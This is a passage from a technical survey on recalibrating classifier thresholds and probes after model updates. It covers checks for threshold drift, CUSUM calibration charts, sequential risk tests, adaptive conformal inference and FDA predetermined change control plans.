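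Ridge regression may do worse because its predictions usually vary less than the values it is fitted to. If realignment makes the spread of normally distributed harmless scores 20% smaller, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate will flag only 0.18% of harmless inputs. The probe then misses more harmful inputs, even if its AUROC is unchanged. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore set a new threshold, using the realigned scores of stored harmless prompts.

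### Checks after an update

An operator may want to check whether an update has damaged a threshold before trying to repair it. Shire and Kim compared several such checks on 156 combinations of update, data set and layer from their first phase. They counted a threshold as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and on average about 103 of the 156 met this criterion.

The first check follows two of Duan's criteria and raises an alarm if AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70. The second estimates the change in the false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of stored harmless prompts' scores, assuming that the scores are normally distributed. It raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or has fallen by at least half. This check doesn't use the prompts on which Shire and Kim measure the final rate, unlike the two-moment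 model they used to explain the changes.

| Check | Damaged thresholds flagged | Undamaged thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damaged thresholds because Duan designed the criteria to detect a loss of ranking, and these updates had hardly affected ranking. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects any change in the distribution of scores, including changes that don't affect the alarm rate, so it wrongly flagged almost half of the undamaged thresholds. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate and needs no assumption about the distribution's shape.

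An operator who has scored these prompts for a check can set a new threshold from the same scores, so the check is most useful for deciding whether an update needs further investigation, for example with labelled harmful prompts.

Duan tried to predict which probes would fail on the updated model before anyone evaluated them on it. The inputs included the type of update, the probe's task and layer, and how well the probe separated the classes on the old model. If only 30% of the probes could be checked, using these predictions to choose them would have found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in AUROC than the alternatives. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to test first, but not to certify them.

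### Limits of unlabelled scores

None of these checks can certify a classifier's probabilities from unlabelled scores. Suppose that after an update, a filter gives half of all messages a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. These scores are compatible with both of the following cases.

| Score | Share of messages | Harmful in case 1 | Harmful in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
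| 0.8 | 50% | 80% | 60% |

The filter is calibrated in the first case and overconfident in the second. Half of all messages are harmful in both, so knowing the overall rate doesn't help distinguish them. Any correction based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so whatever probability it assigns to the messages that scored 0.8 is wrong by at least 10 percentage points in one of the cases.

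Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission, on probes for image-and-text models, which proves more generally that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone is calibrated for every update. A correction can work if the developers know something about the update. In the same submission, the researchers recentred the scores on unlabelled inputs, which repairs the probabilities if the update has moved all the scores by the same amount. But the scores don't show whether it has. Kato's coherence test has the same limit, since it can prove without labels that some predictors are miscalibrated but can't prove that any are calibrated.

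Some changes in the population can still be detected without labels for the new data. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) propose a test for models that classify rows of a table, such as patient records. They briefly fine-tune the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a set of labelled examples. These two goals conflict on familiar data, so if the model can achieve both easily, the batch probably comes from a different population.

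To set the alarm limit, the operator repeats the fine-tuning on K batches known to come from the original population. The chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for α = 5% and 99 batches, if all the batches are exchangeable and the settings are fixed in advance. This guarantee doesn't cover the researchers' main benchmark, because they chose the learning rate using data known to have shifted. Their proof that the alarm works covers only severe shifts, and its condition held on none of the ten data sets where they estimated it. On nine of the ten, however, the two goals conflicted less on shifted data, which is the effect the proof relies on. In tests on 14 data sets, the method detected harmful shifts at least as well as existing detectors and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. It doesn't produce new probabilities after an alarm, or show that the old ones are still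 valid when there is no alarm.

### Control charts for calibration

If outcomes become known after each prediction, an operator can monitor calibration directly. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have used since the 1950s to detect small, lasting changes in a process. The chart keeps a running total of the evidence that the probabilities are wrong in a particular way.

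Suppose the operator wants to detect a doubling of the true odds. For a predicted probability p, the chart adds ln(2/(1 + p)) if the event happens and ln(1/(1 + p)) if it doesn't. Each amount is the logarithm of the outcome's probability under doubled odds divided by its probability under the original prediction. For p = 0.1, an event adds 0.60 and a non-event subtracts 0.10. On average, the total falls by 0.026 per prediction if 10% is correct and rises by 0.031 if the odds have doubled, which makes the true probability 18%. The chart resets negative totals to zero so that a long period of good calibration doesn't hide a later failure.

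An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the operator simulates outcomes that follow the predicted probabilities and chooses a level that the simulated totals rarely exceed. In tests, the chance of a false alarm was set at 0.5% per step, so false alarms should come after 200 steps on average. The measured averages were 205 to 234 steps. When the odds had doubled, the alarm came after an average of 37 steps with one prediction per step and 20 steps with three.

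Franck and colleagues also trained a network to tell vehicles from animals in small photographs, leaving out aeroplanes and birds. After correcting its probabilities, they monitored 3,500 photographs without aeroplanes or birds, and the chart stayed below its limit. They then included aeroplanes and birds in half of the remaining photographs, and the chart raised an alarm at the 33rd photograph after the change. They had set the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 100,000 per photograph, so the alarm was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

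One chart tested for probabilities that were too extreme and another for higher odds than predicted. Both detected the change, but two charts that tested for the opposite errors did not. An operator who can't predict how calibration will fail therefore needs several charts, which increases the number of false alarms. The test also favoured the method because the new objects appeared suddenly and in large numbers. The researchers expect detection to take longer if new kinds of object appear only occasionally.

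Franck and colleagues advise operators to find the cause of an alarm before recalibrating. This matters in hospitals, where predicted events may not occur because staff acted on the model's warnings.

### Sequential tests of risk

A CUSUM chart with a constant false-alarm rate eventually raises an alarm even if calibration never changes, and so does an ordinary statistical test if it is repeated indefinitely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run monthly on independent data, has a 46% chance of raising at least one in a year. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks.

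Their test monitors the average of any loss with a known maximum, such as the share of prediction sets that miss the true label.

1. From the old calibration set, compute an upper bound on the original risk, with a failure probability of 2.5%.
2. Choose a tolerance, which is the increase in risk that the operator is willing to accept.
3. As new labels arrive, compute a lower bound on the current risk. The chance that this bound is ever too high, at any time, must also be at most 2.5%.
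4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to fail, so its total probability is at most 5%.

A simple version of step 3 uses Hoeffding's inequality, checks after every 1,000 labels, and gives the k-th check 6/(π²k²) of the 2.5%. Suppose the old certificate limits the miss rate to 10%, the tolerance is 2 points, and an update has raised the true miss rate to 16.4%, as in the example with doubled logits. The alarm then goes off when the lower bound exceeds 12%. If the observed rate matches the true one, the lower bound is 11.8% at the first check and 12.7% at the second, so the alarm comes after 2,000 labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas use sharper bounds that can detect an increase sooner.

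The test raises no alarm for population changes that keep the risk within the tolerance, which saves the operator from retraining a model that still works. The new examples must be independent, but their distribution may keep changing. If it does, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long good period can hide a recent failure. For example, after 9,000 labels at a 10% miss rate and 1,000 at 16.4%, the average is 10.6%. An operator should therefore start a new test with every model update. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a new test at each time point to detect changes at unknown times, although this alters the false-alarm guarantee.

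Labels can arrive late or only for some inputs. If moderators label only the messages that a filter has flagged, the labelled sample contains none of the harmful messages that the filter missed, so the operator would need labels for a random sample of all messages.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A monitor reports a failure but leaves the threshold alone. Gibbs and Candès proposed a method that also corrects the threshold, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It adjusts a working miss rate αₜ after each labelled input and uses it instead of the target α to set the next threshold. The update rule is

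αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the last prediction set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The two effects balance when one set in ten misses.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T inputs,

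observed miss rate − α = (α₁ − α′) / (γT)

where α′ is the working rate after all T updates. That rate can't go below −γ or above 1 + γ. When it is zero or less, the sets contain every label, so there are no misses and the rate rises. When it is 1 or more, the sets are empty, so every set misses and the rate falls. If the working rate starts at 0.1, the difference is therefore at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.01, coverage is within 9.1 percentage points of 90% after 1,000 inputs and within 0.9 points after 10,000.

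This argument doesn't assume exchangeability or even a fixed model, so it holds if developers replace the model halfway through. But the guarantee covers only the average over the whole sequence, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual one. A method that output every label for nine of every ten inputs and no label for the tenth would meet it.

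The correction takes time. For the filter with doubled logits, the miss rate would start at 16.4%, and with γ = 0.01 the excess over 10% would halve after about 90 labelled inputs. A larger γ speeds up the correction but makes the set sizes fluctuate more.

The update also needs the true label before the next prediction. That is realistic for a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, but not for a model that predicts death within 30 days. A hospital that admits 50 patients a day would make about 1,500 predictions with the old threshold before the first 30-day follow-up ended. Calibration replay can set a new threshold before the updated model is used on its first patient, provided the stored examples still represent the hospital's patients.

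### Modified medical devices in the United States

For medical software, changing a model can also require a regulator's permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the original application to market the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should contain three parts:

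- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new marketing submission for each modification it describes. This applies to all three main routes to the US market: 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

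The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). It issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance consists of recommendations, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

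In its summary of the guidance, the FDA asks for a validation method but doesn't prescribe a particular calibration test. A manufacturer could include recertification in that part of the plan. For a model that detects strokes in scans, for example, the plan could require the manufacturer to compute a new threshold after every retraining, using labelled scans kept out of training, and to certify a limit on the share of strokes missed. It could also require recent scans from each hospital, because scans stored at the time of the original application can show the effect of new weights but not of new patients or scanners.
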